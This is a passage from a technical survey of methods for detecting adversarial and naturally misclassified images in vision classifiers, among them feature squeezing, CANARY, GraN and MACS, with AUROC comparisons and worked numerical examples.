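CLIP can compare an image with any phrase, including ones unrelated to the labels. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* uses this to build a detector from 70 general prompts in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP computes the image's similarity to each prompt, and the detector condenses these similarities into 43 numbers.

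Twenty-eight of these numbers describe the groups, four for each: the total of the positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the maximum. Two more measure how evenly the image's similarity is spread over the groups and how far the top group is ahead of the next. Others come from a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. For each linked pair, the detector squares the difference between the image's similarities to the two prompts, then sums the squares over all pairs. If "dog" and "wolf" are linked, an image with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 adds 0.0004 to the sum, while one with 0.30 and 0.10 adds 0.04. The detector also smooths the similarities over the graph and measures how much they change.

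Two numbers are squared Mahalanobis distances computed on the similarities to the two leading groups instead of on the embedding. Two more measure how much the embedding and the similarities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. The last is the length of the embedding. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, combines all 43 numbers into a score.

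Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on three datasets with three CLIP-style models and five attacks. AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.9995 when they trained and tested it on the same attack, and between 0.901 and 0.998 when they trained it only on PGD images and tested it on the other four attacks. One of those four, Flow, bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours, so the detector doesn't depend entirely on the kind of noise that PGD leaves.

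The MSP baseline needs no attacked images to compute its score, and its results varied far more. The table shows AUROCs for the ViT-B/16 model.

| Dataset and attack | MSP | Detector trained on this attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.704 | 0.996 | 0.904 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.626 | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| STL-10, AutoAttack | 0.882 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
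| Tiny-ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.9998 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | 0.9996 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

MSP was clearly worse on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, but often better on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Of the 36 tests on attacks that the detector had not trained on, MSP had the higher AUROC in 10, eight of them on Tiny-ImageNet. One possible reason is that attacks can push confidence well above its normal level on that dataset. A detector set to look for unusually high confidence can flag it as easily as unusually low confidence.

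Most of the detector's performance came from the prompt groups. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, a version with only the group statistics had an AUROC of 0.947. Adding the two stability measures raised it to 0.978, and the full detector reached 0.987. Measuring stability takes a lot of computation because CLIP must process the original image and three altered copies. The full detector took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 6 for MSP or k-NN distance.

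For the detector-aware test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each detector separately and averaged the AUROC over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| k-NN distance | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |

The response profile keeps a lead of about ten points, but it loses much of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC under PGD fell from 0.99 to 0.82 when the attack targeted it. A stronger attack could lower these figures further.

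### Statistics of the image alone

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only an image's pixels, unlike the detectors described so far, which measure what happens inside a model. It describes each image by 51 numbers. Nine summarise how much fine and coarse detail the image contains, 39 describe the strength and direction of changes in brightness, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the image's statistics are from those of a normal reference set. A small conventional classifier, trained on clean and attacked images, then uses these numbers to decide whether the image has been attacked.

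Yang and colleagues tested the method on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks, and on DAmageNet, a published collection of adversarial images. Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when training and testing used the same attack, and between 86.2% and 99.6% on attacks not seen in training.

Most of the errors on unseen attacks came from a misplaced threshold rather than a poor ranking. A small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images was only 86.2% accurate on DAmageNet, but its AUROC was still 0.992. It nearly always ranked the new attacked images above the clean ones, but the threshold it had learned was in the wrong place. Someone who doesn't know which attack to expect has no attacked images to use for adjusting the threshold.

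FeatureLens comes with two theorems, but they guarantee little. The first is that the overall change in the 51 numbers is at least as large as the change in two of them, which is true of any list of numbers. The second is that a straight boundary can separate a clean image from its attacked version. This is true of any two distinct points, and it doesn't imply that one boundary works for many images. The support for FeatureLens comes from its tests, which include no attacks that target the detector.

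FeatureLens gives an image the same score no matter which classifier will receive it, so the score cannot depend on whether that classifier labels the image correctly.

### Why natural errors look normal

Distances in feature space depend on the classifier, but they are still poor at finding natural errors. A naturally misclassified image often has normal features and lies between two classes. Its features are shifted slightly in a direction in which normal images also vary, and this shift barely changes a distance computed over hundreds of features.

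Suppose a classifier has 768 features, each of which varies independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1, and the means for cats and dogs are 6 apart. A typical cat image is √768 ≈ 27.71 from the cat mean, and this distance has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An image halfway between the two classes, but otherwise typical, is √(767 + 9) ≈ 27.86 from either mean. The difference is only a fifth of the distance's standard deviation, so distance would distinguish halfway images from ordinary cat images with an AUROC of about 0.56. Confidence would distinguish them almost perfectly, because an accurate classifier would give the halfway image a 50% chance of being a cat and nearly all other cat images a much higher chance.

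Suppose an attack moves a cat image by 10 in a direction unrelated to either class. The distance becomes √(767 + 100), or 29.4, and the AUROC rises to about 0.96, so the distance score detects this attack even though it misses the ordinary error.

Shin and Kim found the same pattern on shifted versions of ImageNet. On ViT-B/16, MSP had a mean AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.494 for a nearest-neighbour distance and 0.423 for the Mahalanobis distance. A value below 0.5 means that errors tended to look more typical than correct predictions did. The Mahalanobis distance did much better on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, with 0.807, but was still behind MSP's 0.853.

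### What the features add to confidence

A score that performs worse than MSP on its own may still improve it when the two are combined, if it contains different information. Shin and Kim looked for such a score, starting from the observation that MSP reduces all the features to one number. For any given image, the confidence rises fastest in one direction in feature space, and a small step at right angles to that direction leaves the confidence unchanged to first order. On a ViT-B/16 with 768 features, MSP is therefore insensitive to small steps in 767 of 768 directions.

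For example, a classifier with two features, a and b, might have a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)). An image with features (2, 1) and an image with features (5, −2) would both have a confidence of 0.95. If b is between 0 and 2 for nearly all training images of the predicted class, the second image is abnormal, but its confidence does not show this.

The figure of 767 overstates the problem, because the same argument applies to any smooth score that is a single number, including each of the distances above. The ignored directions also change from one image to the next, and many may be irrelevant to errors. As Shin and Kim acknowledge, the argument shows only where extra information could be, so an experiment is needed to find out whether any is there.

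Shin and Kim built many feature scores by varying which directions to keep, how to measure distance, and whether to compare the image with its predicted class or with all training images. When a score was used alone, comparing with the predicted class helped most, raising AUROC by 5.6 points. The choice of directions made a difference of 2.1 points, and the kind of distance 1.5. But when they combined the score with MSP, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points. Most of the class geometry in the features is therefore redundant, because the classifier has already used it to compute the confidence.

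They conclude that the useful distance to add is the distance to the predicted class, measured in the directions that explain little of the variation among training images. Comparing with the predicted class still matters for unusual photographs. On ImageNet-A, the version that used all training images helped less, and with the ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than MSP alone.

### CANARY step by step

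Their method, CANARY, needs no attacked images and no further training of the classifier.

1. Take the training images that the classifier labels correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove these directions from every image's features. On a ViT-B/16 this leaves 256 dimensions.
2. In the leftover directions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly labelled training images of the predicted class.
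3. Find the share of correctly classified validation images that have a greater distance. This is the typicality score, s_r. Rank the confidence against the same images to get s_m, so that both scores run from 0 to 1.
4. Combine them as S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, and treat a low S as a sign of error. Choose w on ordinary validation images.

The weight w was 0.95 for the ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network with a weaker MSP. Suppose two images both have s_m = 0.60, but s_r is 0.50 for the first and 0.02 for the second. With w = 0.80, the second image's low typicality has the same effect as cutting its s_m from 0.60 to 0.27. With w = 0.95, the equivalent cut is only to 0.51, so confidence dominates.

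### Results on 385 conditions

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks and 77 versions of ImageNet, for a total of 385 conditions. The 77 versions are 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002. No other method they tested was as consistent, but many of the gains were small.

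| Network | Weight on MSP, w | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

A gain of 0.0008 means that CANARY puts about eight more pairs in the right order out of every 10,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The count of 382 overstates the breadth of the evidence, since 375 of the 385 conditions are corruptions of the same 50,000 photographs. A weight close to 1 keeps the combined score close to MSP, which limits both possible gains and losses.

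The gains were larger on images that differ from the training data in natural ways. On ImageNet-R, AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4 and by 0.019 for Swin-B. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions, it rose by 0.017 for EfficientNet-B4 but did not rise for ViT-B/16.

CANARY generally helps most where MSP ranks errors badly on ordinary validation images, so a user can estimate the benefit in advance. To check that this wasn't just a difference between designs, Shin and Kim compared two ViT-B/16 networks that differed only in their final training. CANARY improved the one with the better MSP by 0.0008 and the other by 0.0042.

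Results outside this group of networks are more mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 conditions, but a score based on distance to the decision boundary had a higher mean AUROC on both networks. On DINOv2, which was trained without labels, the best method combined MSP with the magnitude of the feature vector.

It is also unclear how much removing the main directions helps. Shin and Kim varied the number they removed from none to 90% of the total, and CANARY's AUROC changed by at most 0.0021. They think the main directions repeat what MSP already contains, so keeping them adds nothing to the combination. The results fit that explanation, but they also show that distance to the predicted class in the full feature space works about as well, so the projection mainly saves memory and computing time.

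CANARY cannot detect an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, because such an image leaves no trace in the leftover directions. An attacker would have reason to create such images, and Shin and Kim leave adversarial tests to future work.

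## Stability of the prediction when the image is altered

A detector can also alter the image slightly, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs. A correct prediction usually stays the same after a small change that preserves the picture's content, such as mirroring or a light blur. A wrong prediction is more likely to change, because the classifier may have scored two classes almost equally or an attacker may have tuned the pixel values precisely. Most of these detectors, which Aldahdooh and colleagues call consistency-based, need only the classifier's outputs, but they have to run it at least twice per image.

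### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to work. Their detector removes some of the detail and checks whether the prediction changes. For CIFAR-10, it has five steps:

1. Make three altered copies of the image. The first has fewer colours, with 5 bits per colour value instead of 8. The second has each value replaced by the median of a 2-by-2 window. The third has each small patch replaced by an average of similar patches nearby.
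2. Run the classifier on the original and on each copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
4. Keep the largest of the three sums as the score.
5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that at most 5% of clean images exceed it.

Reducing the colour depth means rounding each value to the nearest permitted level. With 4 bits, the levels are 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. If an attacker raises a value from 140 to 144, both round to 136 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it from 126 to 130, 126 rounds to 119 and 130 rounds to 136, so the change grows from 4 to 17. A change of 4 crosses a rounding boundary only about a quarter of the time, so rounding removes most of a faint perturbation and distorts the rest.

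The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14. If the classifier rates the original image 90% dog and 10% cat, and a squeezed copy 30% dog and 70% cat, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the detector flags the image. The threshold has to be this high because squeezing also changes the classifier's predictions on clean images. The median filter alone lowered its accuracy on those images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

At this threshold, the detector flagged 84.5% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 22% of failed attacks and 4.9% of clean images. The detection rate varied a lot between attacks, each tested on about 50 images. It was at least 98% for every version of Carlini-Wagner and 84 to 88% for JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. It was 77% for DeepFool, 55% for BIM and 21% for FGSM.

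Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM are harder to detect because they change the image more. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. The BIM images had a mean L2 change of 0.37, while images from the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner had a larger change, 0.45 to 0.53, and the detector caught almost all of them. The type of attack may also matter, since FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were the only untargeted attacks in the test and had the three lowest detection rates on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An untargeted attack can produce whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and that label may be less likely to change under squeezing than one the attacker chose in advance.

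### The mirror-image divergence

Bahat and colleagues set out to catch natural errors and attacks with a single score. They run the classifier on an image and on its mirror image, and compare the two sets of probabilities, p and q, by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = p_1 ln(p_1 / q_1) + … + p_K ln(p_K / q_K)

The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical. Here are two hypothetical pictures of cats:

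| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mirror image of A | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image B | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Mirror image of B | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

For A, which the classifier gets right, D = 0.051 − 0.032 − 0.008 = 0.011. For B, which it gets wrong, D = −0.195 + 1.040 − 0.008 = 0.837. Any threshold between the two values would reject B and accept A, even though the classifier is almost equally confident about both.

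A prediction can change when the image is mirrored, even if the training set included mirrored copies, as many do. Bahat and colleagues point out that such training rewards the right label on each copy separately and doesn't require the two outputs to agree. They found no meaningful difference in how well the score detected errors between CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without mirrored copies.

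The score was very good at detecting attacks aimed only at the classifier. Against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks with a margin of zero, its AUROC was 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.966 on an ImageNet classifier. Enlarging the image by 5% instead of mirroring it gave almost the same results.

Bahat and colleagues compared the mirror-image score with confidence and with dropout, the measure of uncertainty that Feinman and colleagues used. The mirror-image score's advantage over both grew when the attack aimed for a more confident error. On CIFAR-10, raising the attack's margin lowered the AUROC of confidence and dropout to about 0.5 or lower, while the mirror-image score still detected the attacks. On ImageNet, with the margin at 8, the mirror-image score had an AUROC close to 1.

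On natural errors, the same score was barely better than confidence. The table gives AUROCs for ordinary classifiers.

| Detector | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Dropout | 0.803 | 0.834 | not tested |
| KL divergence | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Trained network | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The divergence did slightly worse than confidence on versions of the classifiers that had also trained on perturbed images, by 0.012 for STL-10 and 0.017 for CIFAR-100.

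The asymmetry probably arises because mirroring disrupts adversarial perturbations more than ordinary mistakes. A dog that looks like a cat still looks like one when the image is mirrored, so the classifier tends to repeat its mistake. An adversarial perturbation is fitted to particular pixels, and mirroring moves it to others, where the attacker never tested it.

Bahat and colleagues added the trained network in the last row to improve the detection of natural errors. It receives the logits for the original image and for five altered copies: mirrored, changed in brightness, changed in contrast, converted to grey and slightly blurred. All six lists rank the classes by their logits for the original image, from highest to lowest, so the network can use changes in the leading classes' logits without learning anything about particular classes. For CIFAR-100, it receives the first ten logits from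 each list, 60 numbers in all. It is trained on labelled validation images to detect wrong predictions.

The comparison can't show that the gain of about three points over confidence comes from stability alone, because the network also receives the original logits and is trained on known errors. Either could help without any altered copies. Bahat and colleagues recommend the trained detector only for natural errors, because an attacker could exploit it.

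### GraN

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, use the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights, which training normally uses to correct the network. If the predicted label is well supported, training on it would hardly change the weights, so the gradient is small. A large gradient is therefore a warning. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier and note the predicted label.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the classifier on the blurred copy.
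3. Compute the loss for the blurred copy as if the label from step 1 were the true one, and take its gradient.
4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient within each layer, which gives one number per layer.
5. Combine these numbers by logistic regression into a probability that the prediction is wrong.

The last layer shows how this relates to confidence. Let p be the probability that the blurred copy gives to the label from step 1. The gradient with respect to that label's logit is p − 1, and for every other class it equals the class's probability, so the absolute values add up to 2(1 − p). Each weight in the last layer multiplies one feature, so the total for the layer's weights is

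2(1 − p) × (sum of the absolute values of the features)

Without the blur, p would be the ordinary confidence, and this number would be little more than confidence scaled by the size of the features. If the features add up to 50 and the confidence is 0.99, the number is 1. If blurring lowers the probability of the predicted label to 0.40 and leaves the size of the features unchanged, the number rises to 60. The blur therefore makes the number a measure of stability, although Lust and Condurache report that GraN also works without the blur.

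They compared GraN with LID, the measure of local dimension from the previous section, and retrained both detectors for each cause of error. The classifiers were 87.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 90.3% accurate on SVHN. The table gives AUROCs.

| Cause of the error | GraN, CIFAR-10 | LID, CIFAR-10 | GraN, SVHN | LID, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| Random noise | 0.892 | 0.817 | 0.878 | 0.808 |
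| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.919 | 0.873 |
| BIM, continued past it | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.973 |

The noise test is the most informative about what GraN detects. Lust and Condurache added enough noise to make the classifier wrong on half of the images, then used GraN to separate the wrong predictions from the right ones. The correctly classified images were noisy too, so GraN could not have separated them by detecting noise alone and must respond to the error itself.

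GraN was not compared with confidence on natural errors. Its 0.893 on CIFAR-10 is slightly below the 0.90 to 0.95 that confidence usually reaches there, though those confidence results come from more accurate networks. On MNIST, LID did better than GraN in all seven tests. GraN's clearest advantage is that it needs less storage and computing time than LID. It stores 35 numbers for CIFAR-10, compared with 307,266 for LID, and takes 0.5% of LID's computing time. *GIT* (2023) later combined gradients with invariance to image transformations.

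### A small network trained on the logits

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, also want one detector for every kind of error, but they do not alter the image. They start from the fact that softmax depends only on the differences between logits and discards their overall level. For example, logits of 12, 7 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 0 and −2.

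On MNIST, the discarded logit level was informative. The highest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 for BIM images, 8.8 for FGSM and 3.4 for DeepFool. Aigrain and Detyniecki suggest that it is easier for an attacker to lower the logits of the other classes than to raise the logit of the target class. Their detector, Introspection-Net, is a three-layer network that takes the logits as input and is trained to output 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

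The AUROCs below are for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers produced the "errors" in the first row by covering part of each test image with a black square, so these errors are not quite natural.

| Bad cases | Confidence | Trust score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on partly covered images | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| BIM | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
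| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

The gain is largest for BIM. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.144, which means it was higher for the attacked image than for the clean one in about 86% of pairs, yet the logits still distinguished the two. But Introspection-Net's training data included BIM, FGSM and DeepFool images, and Aigrain and Detyniecki name this need for attack examples as one of its main drawbacks. On natural errors, it gained only two points over confidence. That agrees with the results for the largest logit, which detects natural errors less well than confidence does.

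### Covering part of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image, run the classifier at each position, and compute the entropy of the class probabilities in bits. They average the entropy over all positions and flag the image if this score exceeds a threshold, 0.1 by default.

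Li and colleagues' score is the average entropy of the classifier's output when part of the image is hidden. They present it as a measure of how much the prediction fluctuates, but it doesn't depend on whether the prediction changes as the hidden part moves. If the classifier gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20% at every position, the prediction never changes, but the score is 0.72 and the detector flags the image. If it is certain of "dog" at half of the positions and certain of "cat" at the rest, the prediction is highly unstable, but the entropy is zero at every position and the image passes. With two classes, even a steady confidence of 98.7% gives a score high enough to reach the threshold.

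Li and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, so guessing would be right half the time. With a ResNet-18 and a square of 7 by 7 pixels, accuracy was 96% for JSMA, 90% for DeepFool, 85.5% for FGSM, 76% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM. These figures are optimistic because they tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result. Even so, the precision and recall for BIM imply that the detector flagged 81% of attacked images and about 56% of clean ones.

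The detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy, which was 96% in these tests. With a ResNet-18 that was 80.8% accurate, the detector's accuracy fell to between 52% and 78%. The weaker classifier is less certain about clean images, so more of them look like attacks. Li and colleagues note that the classifier gets some of the high-entropy clean images wrong. The score may therefore also help detect mistakes on clean images, but they count all such warnings as false alarms.

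### When a wrong prediction looks stable

BIM and PGD can push an image far past the decision boundary, and the tests so far give conflicting results on whether this makes an attack harder to detect. The two-class example from the section on confidence helps explain why. The lead is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class, and the score is the sum of absolute differences used in feature squeezing.

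| Case | Lead before | Lead after altering the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 5 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Attack stopped at the boundary | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0.79 |
| Deep attack, perturbation survives | 13 | 11 | 0.00003 |
| Deep attack, perturbation undone | 13 | −5 | 1.99 |

A deep attack looks stable if altering the image only disturbs it, but not if the alteration undoes the attack. In the first three rows, the alteration reduces the predicted class's lead by 2 units. This changes the predicted label for the attack that stopped at the boundary, but the deep attack has such a large lead that its output barely changes, and it looks more stable than the correct prediction. In the last row, the alteration destroys the perturbation, and the classifier returns to the original label with its original lead of 5. This change is more conspicuous because the classifier was so confident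 in the attacker's label.

In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) measured how sensitive the loss is to very small changes in the weights, using the size of its gradient, without blurring the image. For a classifier of two CIFAR-10 classes, 93% of attacked images had a larger gradient than their originals when the BIM attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but only 2% did when it kept going. On MNIST, the shares were 98% and 64%. They explain that the loss is sensitive to small weight changes near the boundary but not deep inside the wrong class. Their CIFAR attack could change each pixel value by 0.1, about three times the usual limit, which left it able to move images far past the boundary.

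GraN shows the opposite pattern, with an AUROC of 0.847 on CIFAR-10 when BIM stopped at the boundary and 0.997 when it continued. The published results don't show why. GraN's blur may undo the perturbation, as in the last row, or its logistic regression, which was trained separately on each attack, may have learned to flag unusually small gradients.

The mirror-image results are better evidence that an alteration can undo a deep attack, because the mirror-image score has no trained part and a high value always counts as suspicious. Li and colleagues found the reverse with their sliding square, where images from BIM, PGD and an improved version of PGD scored close to clean images. They suggest that these attacks remove features of the true class and add features of the wrong one. A small square would then leave most of the false evidence uncovered.

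How well a stability score detects adversarial images depends on the network as well as the attack. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) tested two simple stability scores, one based on random noise and the other on a 2-by-2 median filter, on several classifiers. For PGD images from CIFAR-10, the noise score had an AUROC of 0.920 on a ResNet-18 but 0.517 on a GoogleNet. The median-filter score had an AUROC of 0.930 on the ResNet-18 and 0.520 on the GoogleNet. The dataset and the attack budget were the same for both networks, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a stability score will work on another.

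An attacker can also avoid unstable regions on purpose. The 2018 paper *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* describes a rule that rejects an image if the classifier's output has a large gradient at that image. It reports that an attack with a penalty for detection got past the rule 78% of the time, although its median perturbation size rose from 0.31 to 0.81.

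The direction of the loss gradient can reveal a deep attack even when the gradient's size does not. Dhaliwal and Shintre compared the direction of an image's loss gradient with the directions for a fixed set of training images, and trained a logistic regression on the similarities to detect attacks. On the two-class CIFAR data, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.99 for each of six attacks. When they left the continued version of BIM out of the detector's training data, its accuracy on that attack was still 99.5% on the CIFAR data, but 78% on MNIST.

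Wu and colleagues compare the directions in which small gradient steps move the features. They take one step from the image, one from a copy with noise in at most three pixels, and one from the nearest clean image of the predicted class. The directions are similar for a clean image and differ for an attacked one. They repeat this for each of the four most probable classes and give the similarities to a random forest. Trained only on FGSM images, the detector had an AUROC of 0.997 for PGD on the ResNet-18 and 0.984 on the GoogleNet, where both simple stability scores had been close to guessing.

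## Comparing the detectors on both tasks

Few studies have run the same detectors on natural errors and on attacks. In the most direct comparison, from December 2025, Capelli and colleagues tested detectors built for one task on the other. The classifiers were again VGG16 and ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100. The misprediction detectors were confidence (MSP), DOCTOR and Rel-U, and the adversarial detectors were feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis distance. They also designed a detector for both tasks, Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring (MACS).

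### How MACS works

MACS checks whether the activity an image produces in the network's layers is normal for the class the network predicts. It needs labelled training images but no adversarial examples.

1. Compress the activity of each layer. A singular value decomposition of the layer's weights shows which directions in its input affect its output most. MACS keeps only the values along those directions.
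2. Cluster the compressed values of the training images. A new image then gets a degree of membership in each cluster, and these degrees add up to 1.
3. Turn the clusters into votes. Each cluster votes for the classes in proportion to their share of its training images, and the image's membership in the cluster sets the weight of that vote.
4. Put the votes of all the layers side by side. Capelli and colleagues used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16.
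5. Compare this pattern with the usual pattern for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. The score is the cosine similarity of the two patterns, and a low score is suspicious.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". At an early layer, the image has a membership of 0.9 in a cluster of 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% ships, and 0.1 in a cluster of 10% cats, 80% dogs and 10% ships. The vote for cat is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

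| Votes | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image, early layer | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Usual dog, early layer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Attacked image, last layer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Usual dog, last layer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The similarity is 0.91 over both layers, where 1 is a perfect match, but it would be 0.76 over the early layer alone. Including the last layer hides part of the mismatch because the attack has made that layer look normal. Capelli and colleagues acknowledge that including the last layer influences their results.

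### Results on each task

The table gives AUROCs. The many-layer Mahalanobis detector uses logistic regression to combine the distances from several layers, so it needs examples of bad inputs to train on. Capelli and colleagues trained it either on the same kind of bad input it was tested on or on the other three attacks.

| Detector | VGG16, natural errors | VGG16, PGD | VGG16, Carlini-Wagner | ViT-B/16, natural errors | ViT-B/16, PGD | ViT-B/16, Carlini-Wagner |
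|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DOCTOR | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Rel-U | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, same kind | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
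| Mahalanobis, many layers, other attacks | not tested | 0.90 | 0.54 | not tested | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| MACS | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The misprediction detectors fail on PGD, and the Mahalanobis detectors are poor at finding natural errors. Feature squeezing and MACS do reasonably well on both tasks. Compared with MSP, feature squeezing scores two to four points lower on natural errors and 26 to 41 points higher on PGD. MACS scores three or four points lower on natural errors and about 30 points higher on PGD.

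Capelli and colleagues conclude that detectors that analyse a network's inner layers are more robust to attacks by design. Their results only partly support this. Feature squeezing uses only the classifier's outputs, yet it beat MACS on three of the four attacks on VGG16, which included BIM and DeepFool. The one-layer Mahalanobis detector uses inner features and was close to chance on the same network. However, both detectors that did well on PGD without attack examples use information beyond the output for the original image.

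These results probably overstate how well the adversarial detectors work. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and the researchers scored the detectors only on successful attacks. The whole comparison also uses only one dataset of small images and two networks.

The many-layer Mahalanobis results also depend on the training examples. For ViT-B/16, the detector's AUROC on photographs of places was 0.99 when the regression was trained on such photographs, but 0.03 when it was trained on house numbers, because it had learned to score the distances in reverse. The effect was smaller between attacks, where changing the training examples lowered AUROC by at most 11 points.

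### One threshold for all inputs

Someone running a classifier can't choose a different threshold for each kind of bad input. Capelli and colleagues therefore set one threshold per detector, accepting 95% of correctly classified clean images, and measured the share of bad inputs that got through. This is the closest of their tests to real use. Each table cell gives the share for VGG16 and then for ViT-B/16, and lower is better. The columns for attacks, corrupted images and unfamiliar images average the published results within each group.

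| Detector | Natural errors | Four attacks | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.65, 0.57 | 0.54, 0.50 | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.54, 0.42 | 0.63, 0.60 |
| DOCTOR | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.71, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.37 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.77, 0.82 | 0.57, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.97, 0.83 | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.33 | 0.96, 0.68 |
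| MACS | 0.63, 0.55 | 0.59, 0.39 | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.37 | 0.60, 0.53 |

No detector does well. MACS accepts the smallest overall share of bad inputs on ViT-B/16 and ties with feature squeezing on VGG16, but it still accepts more than half of them. On VGG16, the MACS threshold lowers the error rate on clean images from 23% to 16.5%, compared with 17.0% for MSP and 19.3% for feature squeezing.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of tests. Five of the twelve results behind it are for images corrupted at five strengths, and only four are for attacks. On attacks alone, feature squeezing lets through the fewest adversarial images on both networks, while MACS does worse than MSP on VGG16. Capelli and colleagues also seem to count every corrupted image as bad, even if the classifier still labels it correctly, so the results for corrupted images partly measure how well a detector notices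 corruption.

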